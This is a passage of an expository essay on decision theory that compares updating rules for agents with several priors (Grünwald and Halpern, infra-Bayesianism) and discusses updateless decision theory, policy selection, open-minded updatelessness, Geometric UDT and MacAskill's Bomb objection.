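For a rectangular set, the two sides of the inequality above are equal. Grünwald and Halpern prove that any policy that is optimal after conditioning is then also optimal beforehand. The reverse holds if every prior also gives every observation a positive probability. Otherwise, a plan can be optimal beforehand but choose badly after an observation that the worst prior rules out. In one of their examples, $Y$ has three possible values. Under the first prior, $X$ is always 0, and no guess is right more than a third of the time. Under the second, $X$ is 1 half the time, and when it is, guessing 0 has a 50% chance of being right and guessing 1 has a 40% chance. Before the agent sees $X$, the first prior is the worst case, so planning to guess 1 after $X = 1$ does not make the worst case any worse, even though the agent should guess 0 if $X = 1$ occurs.

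Rectangularity is sufficient for agreement but not necessary. Suppose that $X$ is a fair coin toss unrelated to $Y$, and that the agent has two priors, one giving probability 1 to $Y = 0$ and the other giving probability 1 to $Y = 1$. This set isn't rectangular, because it excludes the possibility that $Y$ matches $X$. But conditioning on $X$ leaves each prior's probabilities for $Y$ unchanged, and the best act afterwards is always part of a best policy. Grünwald and Halpern report a kind of converse due to Epstein and Schneider, that anyone with dynamically consistent preferences can be represented as applying minimax to some rectangular set of priors.

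Grünwald and Halpern also show that an agent loses nothing by ignoring $X$ if, for each distribution of $Y$ the agent considers possible, the set contains a prior with that distribution in which $X$ and $Y$ are independent. The bookie can then always choose a prior under which $X$ gives no information about $Y$, so the agent cannot guarantee a better result by using $X$. The gene example meets this condition.

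Sometimes a third approach does better than either ignoring the data or conditioning every prior. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and a car is equally likely to be behind each. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it and offers the contestant the chance to switch. If the car is behind the contestant's door, the host can open either of the others, and the contestant does not know how he chooses. Grünwald and Halpern add a small penalty for switching, which their calculation applies only when the contestant switches and loses. With a penalty of a tenth of the car's value, the three approaches do as follows.

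| Approach | What the contestant does | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best policy beforehand | Always switch | 0.67 |
| Condition every prior on the door opened | Switch with probability 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Ignore which door the host opened | Keep the first door | 0.33 |

When the host opens door 2 or door 3, the contestant who conditions worries that he opens that door whenever he can. No host can do this for both doors, and always switching wins two times in three whatever the host's habits are.

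Another test is *calibration*. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 10% of the days when they forecast a 10% chance of rain, and so on for other forecasts. For a set of priors, Grünwald and Halpern group together all the observations after which an updating rule gives the same range for $Y$. That range should match the possible probabilities of $Y$ across the whole group. Conditioning fails in the gene example because it gives a range from 0 to 1 after either observation, although the probability across both is 2/3. Ignoring $X$ passes the test, but calibration does not guarantee the best policy either. Grünwald and Halpern prove that if a set contains every mixture of its members, the most precise calibrated rules all condition on some grouping of the observations. In the Monty Hall problem, the only possible groupings keep the two doors separate or combine them, and these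 give the two rules that do worse than always switching.

### Choosing a treatment before or after the experiment

Economists face the same choice when an experiment cannot exactly answer the question they care about. In *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues (2024) study a policymaker who has tested a treatment on volunteers and must decide what fraction of the general population to treat. The average effect in the population may differ from the effect among the volunteers by up to $k$. More data on the volunteers would not narrow this gap.

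The estimate from the experiment is normally distributed around the true effect on the volunteers, with standard deviation $\sigma$. Under each of the policymaker's priors, that effect is equally likely to be $c$ or $-c$, but the priors cover every permitted relationship between it and the effect in the population. The policymaker can either choose a policy in advance that minimises the highest expected regret, or wait for the estimate and minimise the highest posterior expected regret. With $k = 1$, the results are as follows.

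| $c$ | $\sigma$ | Fraction treated if the policy is chosen beforehand | Fraction treated if the act is chosen afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | All after a positive estimate, none after a negative one | The same |
| 0.5 | 1 | All after a positive estimate, none after a negative one | 75% or 25% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 87% or 13%, among other optimal policies | 75% or 25% |

If the policymaker can treat a fraction of the population, the two approaches agree only when $c$ is at least $k$. The effect in the population then has the same sign as the effect on the volunteers, so the experiment is informative about the sign of the population effect.

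When $c$ is smaller, a policymaker who waits for the estimate hedges against the worst relation between the two groups given that estimate. If the estimate is positive and they are about to treat everyone, the worst case is that the treatment works less well in the population than among the volunteers. If the estimate is negative and they are about to treat nobody, the worst case is that the treatment works better in the population. In the second row of the table, the worst-case expected regret, calculated before the experiment, is about 0.61 for waiting and 0.46 for the best policy. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues, like Grünwald and Halpern, describe the difference in terms of when an imaginary opponent moves.

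A larger experiment can even make the two approaches disagree. Suppose the policymaker must treat everyone or no one, and $c$ is 0.5. With $\sigma = 1$, both approaches recommend treatment exactly when the estimate is positive. If a larger experiment lowers $\sigma$ to 0.5, someone who waits for the estimate still uses a threshold of zero, but the best thresholds chosen beforehand are about 0.16 and −0.16. Someone who waits and can treat a fraction will leave a quarter of the population untreated however large the estimate is. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues show that, for some combinations of small $c$ and large $k$, another policy does better judged by the worst-case regret for each possible effect on the volunteers.

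They do not recommend either approach in general. But the late-moving opponent is hard to justify here, for much the same reason as in the gene example. To make this set of priors rectangular, the policymaker would have to allow the difference between the volunteers and the population to depend on the random error in the estimate. Sampling error in an experiment seems unlikely to affect how well a treatment works on people who did not take part.

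### Three ways to keep to the plan

The agent can prevent the conflict by using only rectangular sets, as Epstein and Schneider's result suggests. In the gene example, this means either giving up something the agent knows or claiming to know something they don't. The smallest rectangular set that contains all the agent's priors is the set of all distributions. With that set, the agent would toss a coin from the start, which is consistent but no better. The agent could instead shrink the set to a rectangular one that keeps the overall probability of $Y = 1$ at 2/3. Such a set must give a single probability of $Y = 1$ after each observation that may occur, as if the agent knew how $X$ and $Y$ were related. If two priors disagreed about that probability, the set would also have to include a prior that combines the conditional probability from one with everything else from the other, and this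 would change the overall probability.

Another way is to keep the original set but make the update depend on the plan. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff propose finding the best policy first and then updating in a way that keeps it optimal, for example by conditioning only some of the priors. This can work because, as Grünwald and Halpern show, the policy with the lowest worst-case loss is always a best response to some single distribution, either in the set or a mixture of its members. In the gene example, $X$ and $Y$ are independent under one such distribution, so conditioning it on $X$ still gives a probability of 2/3. In the Monty Hall problem, one such distribution has the host choose at random when he has a choice, and conditioning on that host's behaviour leads the contestant to switch.

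The chosen distribution generally depends on the losses as well as the evidence, as the prior behind the minimax policy did in the disease test. An agent who updates this way uses different distributions for different decisions, so the distributions are more like reasons constructed to support a plan than like beliefs. Ritov made the same complaint about priors that imitate frequentist estimators.

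The third way is to keep all the priors, along with a record of how well the plan would have done if the agent had observed something else. Updating works this way in *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory developed by the AI alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel. On AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Kosoy said they began with convex sets of probability distributions, which contain every mixture of their members. They moved to more general objects because conditioning each distribution was not dynamically consistent. She noted that an agent could still use the simpler sets by choosing a whole policy in advance and following it.

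### The infra-Bayesian update, step by step

In the gene example, suppose a right guess scores one point and a wrong guess scores none. The agent planned to guess 1 after either observation, and has now seen $X = 0$.

1. For each prior, keep the probabilities of the cases that are still possible, without rescaling them. Let $u$ be the prior probability that $X = 0$ and $Y = 1$, and $v$ the prior probability that $X = 0$ and $Y = 0$.
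2. Add a number $b$ for what the plan would have earned, on average, in the cases now ruled out. If $X$ had been 1, the agent would have guessed 1, so $b$ is the probability that $X = 1$ and $Y = 1$, which is $2/3 - u$.
3. For each act, add its value in the remaining cases to $b$, and choose the act whose lowest total across the priors is highest.

If the agent now guesses 1 with probability $q$, the total under a given prior is

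$$qu + (1 - q)v + \tfrac{2}{3} - u$$

The table gives the totals for three of the priors, and the lowest totals in the whole set.

| Prior | $b$ | Guess 1 | Guess 0 | Toss a coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X$ is a fair coin toss, independent of $Y$ | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 7/12 |
| $X = 0$ exactly when $Y = 1$ | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| $X = 0$ exactly when $Y = 0$ | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Lowest total in the set | | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

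Guessing 1 has a total of 2/3 under every prior, so the agent keeps to the plan. Under the prior in the third row, the guess is now certain to be wrong, so an agent who conditions would not risk it. But under the same prior, guessing 1 would always have been right after $X = 1$, and this counts in the plan's favor in $b$.

Kosoy and Appel then rescale the totals so that being certainly wrong now is worth 0 and being certainly right now is worth 1, which doesn't change the ranking. In this example, even an agent certain to be right now would have a lowest total of only 2/3, so guessing 1 gets a rescaled score of 1. That score is not the agent's probability of being right. As with Cox's two instruments, a procedure can select a good act without giving a suitable measure of confidence.

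The update also keeps the agent to a bad plan. If the agent had planned to toss a coin after $X = 1$, then $b$ would be half the probability that $X = 1$. After $X = 0$, tossing a coin would then have a lowest total of 1/2, and guessing 1 would have a lowest total of only 1/3. Like the absent-minded driver, this agent can keep a plan that nobody would choose from scratch, because no change at a single observation improves it. The agent still has to compare whole policies to find the best plan.

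### How infra-Bayesianism represents predictors

An agent facing a predictor can treat the prediction as another thing it has no probability for. In Newcomb's problem, the set would contain one possibility in which the predictor expected the agent to take one box and filled the opaque box, and another in which she expected it to take both and left the opaque box empty. With only this set, the agent would take both boxes, because the worst case is always an empty box. Kosoy and Appel therefore add a rule that the agent receives an enormous or infinite reward if it contradicts the prediction. A possibility in which the agent does so is never the worst case, so the agent ignores it.

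An agent who takes one box then has a worst case of \$1,000,000, since an empty box would mean the prediction was wrong, while an agent who takes both has a worst case of \$1,000. The reward for contradicting the predictor is imaginary and is used only to rule out the cases where she is wrong.

In counterfactual mugging, the record of other branches, $b$, also matters. Suppose the agent has seen tails. If Omega predicted payment, $b$ is half of \$10,000, or \$5,000, and paying costs half of \$100, so the total is \$4,950. Paying rules out the case where Omega predicted refusal, because it would contradict the prediction. The worst-case total is therefore \$4,950 for paying and zero for refusing, so the agent pays even after seeing the coin.

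Transparent Newcomb is harder, at least when a perfect predictor simulates the agent seeing a full box. If she wrongly predicts that the agent would take both boxes, she leaves the second box empty, and the agent can never prove her wrong. In the worst case, every policy then earns at most \$1,000, so the agent has no reason to plan to take only the second box when it is full. A small chance that the box is full anyway would fix this if the reward for contradicting the prediction were infinite, but a large finite reward might not be enough. Kosoy and Appel can instead describe the problem by listing what may happen under each policy. This works, but the description no longer has the usual form of a learning problem, in which the world responds to the agent's acts.

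Kosoy told AXRP that infra-Bayesianism gives a fully mathematical solution to problems like these, "or at least a very large class of those problems". It does not solve all of them. In Newcomb's problem, the solution comes from the way the theory links predictions to acts. It does not depend on carrying values forward, since the agent observes nothing before it chooses.

### What an infra-Bayesian agent can learn

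Kosoy's main aim was to help agents learn about a world too complicated for them to describe. A Bayesian's predictions have good guarantees if one of their hypotheses is exactly right. But a computer can only use hypotheses simple enough for it to compute, and Kosoy described Bayesian agents as having "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". An agent whose world contains other agents like itself, or predictors of its behaviour, should not be certain of that.

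In infra-Bayesianism, each hypothesis is a convex set of distributions, and the agent has an ordinary prior over these hypotheses. A hypothesis can therefore describe one aspect of the world and leave the rest open. Kosoy's example is an endless sequence of bits in which every second bit is 0 and the others could be anything. An infra-Bayesian can learn this pattern without making any claim about the other bits, whereas a Bayesian who averages over the distributions that fit this pattern assigns definite probabilities to those bits.

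Suppose the agent earns 1 for each bit it guesses correctly. If it knew the pattern, it could be right about every second bit and toss a coin for the others, and so guarantee an average of 0.75 per bit. An agent that learns the pattern should come close to this average in the long run, even if an opponent chooses the other bits. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy said that regret bounds can be generalised to sets of distributions in this way, and that Markov decision processes, a standard model of step-by-step choice, can be too.

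Regret here is how much less the agent earns than it could have guaranteed if it had known which hypothesis was true. Having no regret is a weaker standard than it may sound, because the agent can earn 0.75 per bit forever and still meet it if the other bits follow a pattern that none of its hypotheses describes. A regret guarantee is also not possible for every collection of hypotheses. For example, if one wrong act can ruin the agent, it may not survive long enough to learn which act to avoid.

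The prior over hypotheses is essential for learning. Suppose the agent in the gene example sees thousands of patients and learns afterwards which of them had the condition. If its only hypothesis lets the relation between the gene and the condition vary between patients, it will guess 1 forever and be right two-thirds of the time. If it also gives some weight to the hypothesis that carriers of one variant always have the condition and carriers of the other never do, it can learn this and eventually always be right.

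### Does it learn from the data?

A critic could object that an agent who keeps track of what would have happened otherwise is not really learning from the data. Suppose the agent in the gene example also knows that half of all patients carry each variant. The best policy is to guess 1 for every patient with $X = 1$. A right guess after $X = 0$ is always worth 1, but the best choice after $X = 0$ still depends on how much a right guess would have been worth after $X = 1$.

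| Value of a right guess after $X = 1$ | Best probability of guessing 1 after $X = 0$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 1 |

The rows have the same priors and observation, and differ only in the stakes for a situation that the agent now knows did not arise. This resembles the classical complaint that, under fixed error rates, an instrument nobody used could change the interval a statistician should give.

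A defender of infra-Bayesianism can reply that the agent does learn, because a prior that made the observation less likely has smaller probabilities left after the update. With only one prior, $b$ adds the same amount to every act, so the agent chooses as an ordinary Bayesian would. With several priors, $b$ preserves information that conditioning loses. After $X = 0$, the probability of $Y = 1$ could be anywhere from 1/3 to 1, but if it is 1/3, every patient with $X = 1$ has the condition. An agent who considers only patients with $X = 0$ would miss this connection.

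This answers the charge that the agent ignores the evidence, but it does not show why a good result in the other branch should make up for a bad one in this branch. In a clinic that sees many patients with each variant, successes with one group plainly do offset errors with the other. When someone makes a single guess about one patient, nothing happens in the other branch, so the offset exists only in the evaluation made beforehand.

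The dependence on unrealised stakes comes from combining policy-level evaluation with the worst case, since it disappears with a single prior. It also disappears for someone who follows Walley and prefers one option to another only if the first does at least as well under every prior. Grünwald and Halpern report Walley's result that conditioning is the only correct way to update under this rule. In the original gene example, before seeing $X$, this person prefers always guessing 1 to tossing a coin. Afterwards they have no preference between the two, so they have no reason either to abandon the plan or to keep to it.

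## Which prior an updateless agent should use

An agent with a single prior avoids the conflicts that arise with several. But an updateless agent keeps using that prior for every decision, so a mistake in it can last much longer than it would for an agent that conditions on the data.

### A prior that evidence does not replace

In counterfactual mugging, let $h$ be the prior probability of heads, the side on which Omega may pay out \$10,000. A policy of paying after tails is worth

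$$10{,}000h - 100(1-h)$$

This is positive when $h$ is above 1/101, so an agent with a prior of 1/50 pays and an agent with a prior of 1/200 refuses. Seeing the coin land tails changes neither decision, even though it is the strongest possible evidence about the toss.

Evidence about the coin's bias is a subtler case. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes a mugging with stakes of \$10 and \$100, in which every possible bias is equally likely beforehand. Omega flips the coin several times to demonstrate it before the toss that counts. Whether the agent should use what it learns from the demonstration depends on how Omega predicts.

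If Omega considers what the agent would do after seeing exactly those flips, the best policy is to pay when the estimated probability of tails is below 10/11. Ten demonstration flips that all land tails raise the estimate to 11/12, so the agent should refuse. Suppose instead that Omega pays out with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying if asked, across all the demonstrations it might have seen. Planning to pay after any given demonstration then adds ten times as much to the expected reward as to the expected cost, so the agent should pay however the flips land.

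Under Omega's second method, an agent with a poor prior keeps acting on it whatever it observes. Suppose the coin is fair, but the agent starts out as confident that it favors tails as if it had already seen 18 tails in a row. Its prior probability of heads is 1/20, below the 1/11 needed to make paying worthwhile. If the demonstration then shows ten heads and ten tails, its estimate rises to 11/40. Under the first method the agent now pays, because the evidence has raised its estimate above 1/11. Under the second it refuses, and it would still refuse after a million flips, half of them heads.

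The same agent could use the flips to predict the next one, as in Dai's urn, because its prediction affects nothing else. When its choice does affect what happens after other observations, it weighs those cases by the prior, and no later evidence changes the weights. For example, if the prior gives enough weight to No-mega, who rewards people for refusing Omega, the agent will refuse Omega even after meeting Omega. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, in its version of May 2026, objects that UDT "in some senses, does not learn".

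Conditioning has limits too. It cannot raise a probability from zero, and *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* points out that no Bayesian can include every possible truth in the prior, even in theory. But if the prior includes the truth and gives it too little weight, a conditioning agent can usually recover.

### When the coin is a digit of pi

Omega can use a mathematical fact instead of a coin. Suppose it picks a decimal digit of pi so far along that nobody has computed it. The terms are the same as before, with an odd digit replacing tails and an even digit replacing heads.

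An agent that has not computed the digit has the same reason to plan to pay. But ordinary probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of one. If the digit is odd, a prior that obeys the theory gives "even" a probability of zero, and the agent refuses to pay. An agent that pays must therefore have a prior that gives some mathematical truths a probability below one.

It is hard to say how much mathematics to leave out of the prior. The first digit of pi after the decimal point is 1, and few people would want to pay Omega on the grounds that it might have been even. A prior with too little mathematics to settle that digit would probably also have too little to determine what most policies lead to. If the prior includes too much mathematics, it contains the answer to Omega's question, and the agent has no reason to pay.

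*Logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It treats the probabilities as prices in a market and adjusts them so that traders with limited computing power cannot exploit them indefinitely. The prices improve as the method runs, but according to Demski and colleagues, the early ones can be almost anything. An agent that used these early prices as its prior would commit itself to more or less arbitrary plans.

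### Choosing a policy early

Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) proposes a compromise between the earliest beliefs and the latest ones. The agent thinks for a while, chooses a policy, thinks for much longer, and then does what the policy prescribes. If it has time for $n$ steps of logical induction, it proceeds as follows:

1. Run the induction for only $f(n)$ steps, where $f(n)$ is much smaller than $n$. Demski's example is $\log n$, which for a million steps is about 20 if the logarithm is to base 2.
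2. Use the resulting probabilities to estimate the expected utility of each policy on a list. A policy here is a program that takes the agent's later beliefs as its input and returns an act.
3. Choose the policy with the highest estimate, or occasionally a random one, so that the agent finds out what other policies lead to.
4. Run the induction for all $n$ steps, give the resulting beliefs $P_n$ to the chosen policy, and perform the act it returns.

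Leaving out the random choices, the rule is

$$\delta_n = \arg\max_\delta\, \mathbb{E}_{f(n)}[U \mid \delta], \qquad \text{act} = \delta_n(P_n)$$

This has the same form as UDT 1.1, with the beliefs at step $f(n)$ as the prior and the beliefs at step $n$ as the observation. In the pi version of the mugging, the agent chooses a policy of paying before it can compute the digit. It may compute the digit later, but by then it is following that policy.

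Demski goes through a series of problems, and finds that the agent converges on the right policy in these as $n$ grows.

| Problem | What the agent does | Why it works |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between \$5 and \$10 | Takes \$10 | Random choices correct any false belief that taking \$10 is harmful |
| Mugging with a digit of pi | Pays | The digit is still unknown at step $f(n)$ |
| Agent Simulates Predictor | Takes one box | The predictor has time to work out which policy the agent chose |
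| Planting flowers | Plants them | The agent does not yet know whether it exists |
| XOR blackmail | Refuses | Paying does not change the chance of termites |

In the flowers problem, someone builds an agent to plant flowers and runs it only after confirming from its code that it will. The agent would prefer not to plant flowers, but it would rather plant them than never have existed. An agent that already knows it exists sees no reason to plant, so the solution fails if the agent can infer its own existence by step $f(n)$.

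Policy selection seems to fail in a problem called Troll Bridge. Crossing a bridge is worth 10 and staying put is worth 5, but if the agent crosses because of one of its random choices, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. The agent should cross whenever it is choosing deliberately. But if it had a proof that crossing leads to 0, it would cross only at random, and crossing would lead to 0. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that if "crossing leads to 0" has a proof, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can prove the statement itself. The agent therefore concludes that crossing leads to 0 and stays put.

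A better prior does not help, since an agent that starts out in favour of crossing will eventually find the proof. A slower $f$ only delays the discovery. Demski had not checked the argument in detail, and the researcher Paul Christiano doubted it in a comment.

### How early is early enough

Demski gives no rule for choosing $f$ and calls policy selection a "dirty trick" partly for this reason. A faster-growing $f$ lets the agent plan better and reach sensible policies sooner, but the agent will more often know the digit before it has chosen a policy. If $f$ grows slowly, the agent will pay Omega even for fairly easy digits.

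Years later, Richard Ngo asked in a comment whether an even earlier stage, $f(f(n))$, could decide how to use the beliefs at $f(n)$. Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on the problem, replied that they had tried adding such levels. Extra levels give more protection against learning the wrong thing, but they also let a very ignorant stage make more of the decisions. Soto thinks the problem has no general solution. An early stage is chaotic because the agent has taken in too little information, but by a late stage it has taken in a dangerous amount. The agent could know exactly which information to keep out only if it had already thought about that information or was lucky in its prior.

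An agent that keeps information out of its prior can lose the value of that information. Suppose it might meet Omega, or might meet a quiz host who pays \$1,000 for knowing whether the same digit is odd. If it foresees both meetings, it loses nothing, because it can plan to compute the digit, answer the host and still pay Omega. If it cannot list in advance the situations where the digit will be useful, it needs a general rule for which of its later conclusions may change its plans. The agent can lose the \$4,950 that paying Omega was worth beforehand if the rule admits the digit, and it loses whatever the digit would have been worth in situations it did not plan for if the rule excludes it.

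Demski told Ngo that it would be better to respect human intuitions about what to be updateless about. An AI that conditions on too little could give up control to beings that people do not think exist, and one that conditions on too much could miss chances to cooperate. Soto agreed that progress would have to come from studying the priors people have. That is probably right, but it means giving up on finding $f$ by mathematics alone.

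In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues look instead for conditions that would make the early beliefs less harmful. They want the agent to treat the results of its own thinking as it treated the demonstration flips, acting as if it had updated on them whenever that is advantageous. To define a policy over such results, they have to specify what the agent observes when it thinks, and they choose its entire set of beliefs. But at any step the agent has probabilities for only finitely many statements, and a statement listing all those probabilities would be longer than any statement that has one. The agent therefore has no probability for the observations it is planning for.

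In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat has proposed a way to extend the beliefs to these longer statements so that the agent's changes of mind can count as ordinary conditioning. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this extension and some further conditions on the beliefs will be enough to adapt UDT 1.0 to agents that are still working out the mathematics. They say an earlier attempt with Soto produced a version of UDT that was not very good.

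### Possibilities the agent had not thought of

A prior can also be poor because it omits a possibility. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, consider an agent who commits to a plan and then thinks of a possibility that would have changed the plan. Their example is a game of Chicken, in which two players each dare or swerve. If both dare, they crash and Alice gets −10. Her opponent moves first, but has perfectly predicted her policy. If she would dare whatever happens, the opponent does best to swerve, and she gets 0. If she would swerve when the opponent dares, the opponent dares and she gets −1. Alice therefore plans always to dare.

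The opponent dares anyway, and Alice considers for the first time that some opponents might be "crazy" and dare regardless of what they predict. A *closed-minded* updateless agent ignores this and keeps to the plan. An *open-minded* one asks what probability $p$ she should have given to crazy opponents at the start, and follows the policy that would have been best with that prior. Always daring would have been worth $-10p$, and swerving when the opponent dares would have been worth $-1$, so she swerves if $p$ is above 1/10.

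This is different from conditioning on the opponent's move. Suppose Alice decides that $p$ should have been 1/20. With that value, always daring had an expected payoff of −0.5 beforehand, so she keeps to it. Since a sane opponent would have predicted this and swerved, she can be sure she is about to crash.

Opponents can also exploit open-mindedness. If a sane opponent knows that Alice will swerve once she thinks of crazy opponents, it can dare in order to make her think of them. She then gets −1 against an opponent who would have swerved for a closed-minded player. Macé and colleagues describe a variant in which Alice keeps her old plan whenever revising it would make her exploitable in this way, but she then crashes into every crazy opponent. They show that no version can always avoid exploitation and also always follow the policy that is best under the revised prior. They prefer the version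 that follows that policy.

Alice's decision depends on whether $p$ is above 1/10, and the theory does not supply $p$. Macé and colleagues assume a method for setting priors. They mention giving each hypothesis equal probability, which would make $p$ 1/2, and thinking about what sort of evolution produces opponents. They also discuss *reverse Bayesianism*, a rule that keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old hypotheses when a new one appears. The rule does not directly limit the probability of the new hypothesis, which is the number Alice needs. Its critics add that thinking of a new possibility can be a good reason to change the old ratios.

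### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) offers a more definite procedure. His example is a superintelligent AI whose builders think humans are equally likely to value puppies or rainbows. Soon after it starts running, the AI can find out which. Making rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and making puppies is worth 90 if humans value puppies. Anything else is worth nothing.

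If people care only about what the AI does in the actual world, an updateless AI will find out what they value and make it. But people might also care about what the AI *would* have made if human values had been different. Demski, following another researcher's suggestion, calls such values "nosy neighbors". The table gives the expected utility of each policy when people care about both cases equally.

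| Policy | Values cover the actual case only | Values cover both cases |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what humans value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what humans do not value | 0 | 95 |

With nosy values, the AI will always make rainbows, even after learning that humans value only puppies.

Demski's remedy treats the two hypotheses like parties to a negotiation. If they fail to agree, the AI follows $\delta_0$, the policy of an agent that conditions on what it learns. It departs from $\delta_0$ only to maximise the product of the hypotheses' gains, a rule known as the Nash bargaining solution:

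$$\prod_i \left(\mathbb{E}_i[U \mid \delta] - \mathbb{E}_i[U \mid \delta_0]\right)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_i$ is the expected value if hypothesis $i$ is true. One reader pointed out that the product of two losses is also positive, so the rule must exclude policies that lower the expected value under any hypothesis. In the example, $\delta_0$ is worth 100 if humans value rainbows and 90 if they value puppies. More rainbows would mean fewer puppies, so no policy increases both values, and the AI has no reason to ignore either hypothesis.

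The result would be different if each product were easier to make in the case where people do not value it. Suppose that puppies made in the rainbow case counted for 180 under the puppy hypothesis, and rainbows made in the puppy case counted for 200 under the rainbow hypothesis. Swapping would then double the value under each hypothesis, so the AI would make puppies for people who value rainbows. Those people would approve only if their values really were that nosy.

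The policy that Geometric UDT picks still maximises expected utility under some prior, as Wald's complete class theorem would suggest. Demski calls this the "fair" prior, as opposed to the "honest" prior, which reflects the builders' beliefs. In the original nosy example, the fair prior gives rainbows a probability of 9/19, at which all four policies tie. Nobody needs to believe that figure, because it comes from the payoffs of 100 and 90, much as the doctor's minimax policy implied a prior of 4/9 whatever the share of sick patients.

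A reader objected that if it really doesn't matter under either hypothesis which case is actual, always making rainbows is correct, because rainbows are cheaper. Demski replied that he wanted a guarantee about people's true values, whatever they turn out to be, and said his argument had "a somewhat frequentist flavor". The argument resembles frequentist ones in that its guarantee holds for each hypothesis separately, not just on average. UDT was already comparing whole policies when it chose to make only rainbows, so the improvement comes from changing the criterion.

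The method breaks down when two hypotheses are exact opposites. One loses whatever the other gains, so the product is never above zero, and the AI becomes indifferent to improvements that would help all the other hypotheses. Demski expects that with machine learning, every hypothesis will often have an opposite, in which case no policy can improve on $\delta_0$ for all of them. He suggests protecting only a coalition of hypotheses that very likely includes human values, and someone would have to choose that coalition.

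### Dai's doubts

Other agents make it harder to choose how early to commit. In Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, because the other must then swerve. An agent that predicts its opponent's move before settling its own policy risks being the one who swerves, so it has a reason to commit before thinking much about the opponent, using a cruder prior. If both agents reason this way, they crash. Wei Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) notes that such races extend into "logical time", the order in which agents reach their conclusions rather than the order in which they act. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, another of Demski's posts, concludes that UDT lacks the concepts for coordination between agents, and links this to UDT's difficulties with logical uncertainty.

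The race is one of seven problems on Dai's list, most of which he described as wide open. Some concern UDT's assumptions. Its utility function leaves out the particular concern people seem to have for themselves. UDT treats the dispute between halvers and thirders as a difference in preferences but doesn't explain where those preferences come from. It also assumes that agents can read their own source code, which people cannot, and it still needs a definition of what would follow if an algorithm returned a different output.

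Dai also finds game theory more confusing under UDT, and gives a case in which CDT agents do better. In a population where 99% follow UDT and 1% follow CDT, and nobody can tell which is which, random pairs play a prisoner's dilemma once. With the payoffs from the earlier twin example, the UDT agents cooperate and average \$990,000, while the CDT agents defect and average \$991,000. Dai wrote that he was no longer sure UDT was on the right track.

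These approaches replace the problem of choosing a prior with other problems that nobody has solved. An agent using policy selection needs a value for $f$. Alice needs a view about what she should have believed, and the builders of the puppy-making AI need a list of hypotheses and a fallback policy. These may be easier to choose than the correct prior, because people have some intuitions about them. But the agent's own experience is a poor guide to whether they were chosen well. When the digit is odd, an agent that pays Omega sees only that it has lost \$100, whether or not its prior was a good one.

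## Whether acts and policies are rival objects of evaluation

Suppose that an agent has a good prior, and that paying Omega really is part of the best policy. It still doesn't follow that the agent should pay after seeing tails. Getting from the policy to the act takes an argument with three premises:

1. *Average results*: a decision procedure is good to the extent that it does well on average over the situations it might face.
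2. *Best procedure*: the procedure with the best average results is the one that carries out the best policy.
3. *Inheritance*: the rational act in any situation is the one that the best policy prescribes there.

Most of the dispute is about inheritance, but the other two premises also need some care.

"Average results" could mean several things. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) complains that Yudkowsky and Soares defend functional decision theory (FDT) using different measures of success, sometimes counting utility over a whole life, sometimes over many repetitions of one problem, and sometimes over possible worlds that the agent isn't in. Demski suggested using expected utility under the prior for the problem. MacAskill thought this led to absurd advice. Suppose someone's prior was that they prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but they have since tasted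 both and prefer hummus. Maximising expected utility under the prior seems to require ordering avocado. Demski replied that a policy can respond to what the person has learned. Under the prior, ordering whichever sandwich turns out to taste better has higher expected utility than always ordering avocado. The agreement theorem covers this case, so the objection fails.

The premise about the best procedure holds only if the choices a procedure produces are all that matters about it. MacAskill imagines a world where people burn followers of FDT at the stake. Someone there who made the same choices for other reasons would have the same policy but be safe. Thinking also takes time, and MacAskill expects the best procedure for a human to consist mostly of rough rules. Defenders of policy-level evaluation can avoid both problems by considering only agents with unlimited computing power, in situations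 where the results depend on their choices and not on how they reached them, but inheritance would still be open to dispute.

### Bomb

MacAskill's main example against inheritance is Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty, and taking it costs \$100. Left contains a bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to find out which box it would take. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted that the agent would take Right, and otherwise put nothing there. She makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

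CDT and EDT recommend Right, and FDT recommends Left. Let $B$ be the amount of money that would be as bad to lose as burning to death. The policy of taking Left has an expected loss of $10^{-24}B$, and the policy of taking Right has an expected loss of \$100. Left is therefore the better policy unless $B$ is more than $10^{26}$ dollars. Someone who would pay at most \$10 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of such a death has a $B$ of \$10 million, so their expected loss from the policy of taking Left is far less than a cent. People take much greater risks whenever they drive somewhere to collect \$100.

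But this agent can see the bomb. MacAskill proposes the principle of *Guaranteed Payoffs*, under which an agent who is certain of the state and of each act's outcome should choose the act with the highest utility. Taking Left violates this principle, because the agent knowingly chooses to burn to death rather than lose \$100.

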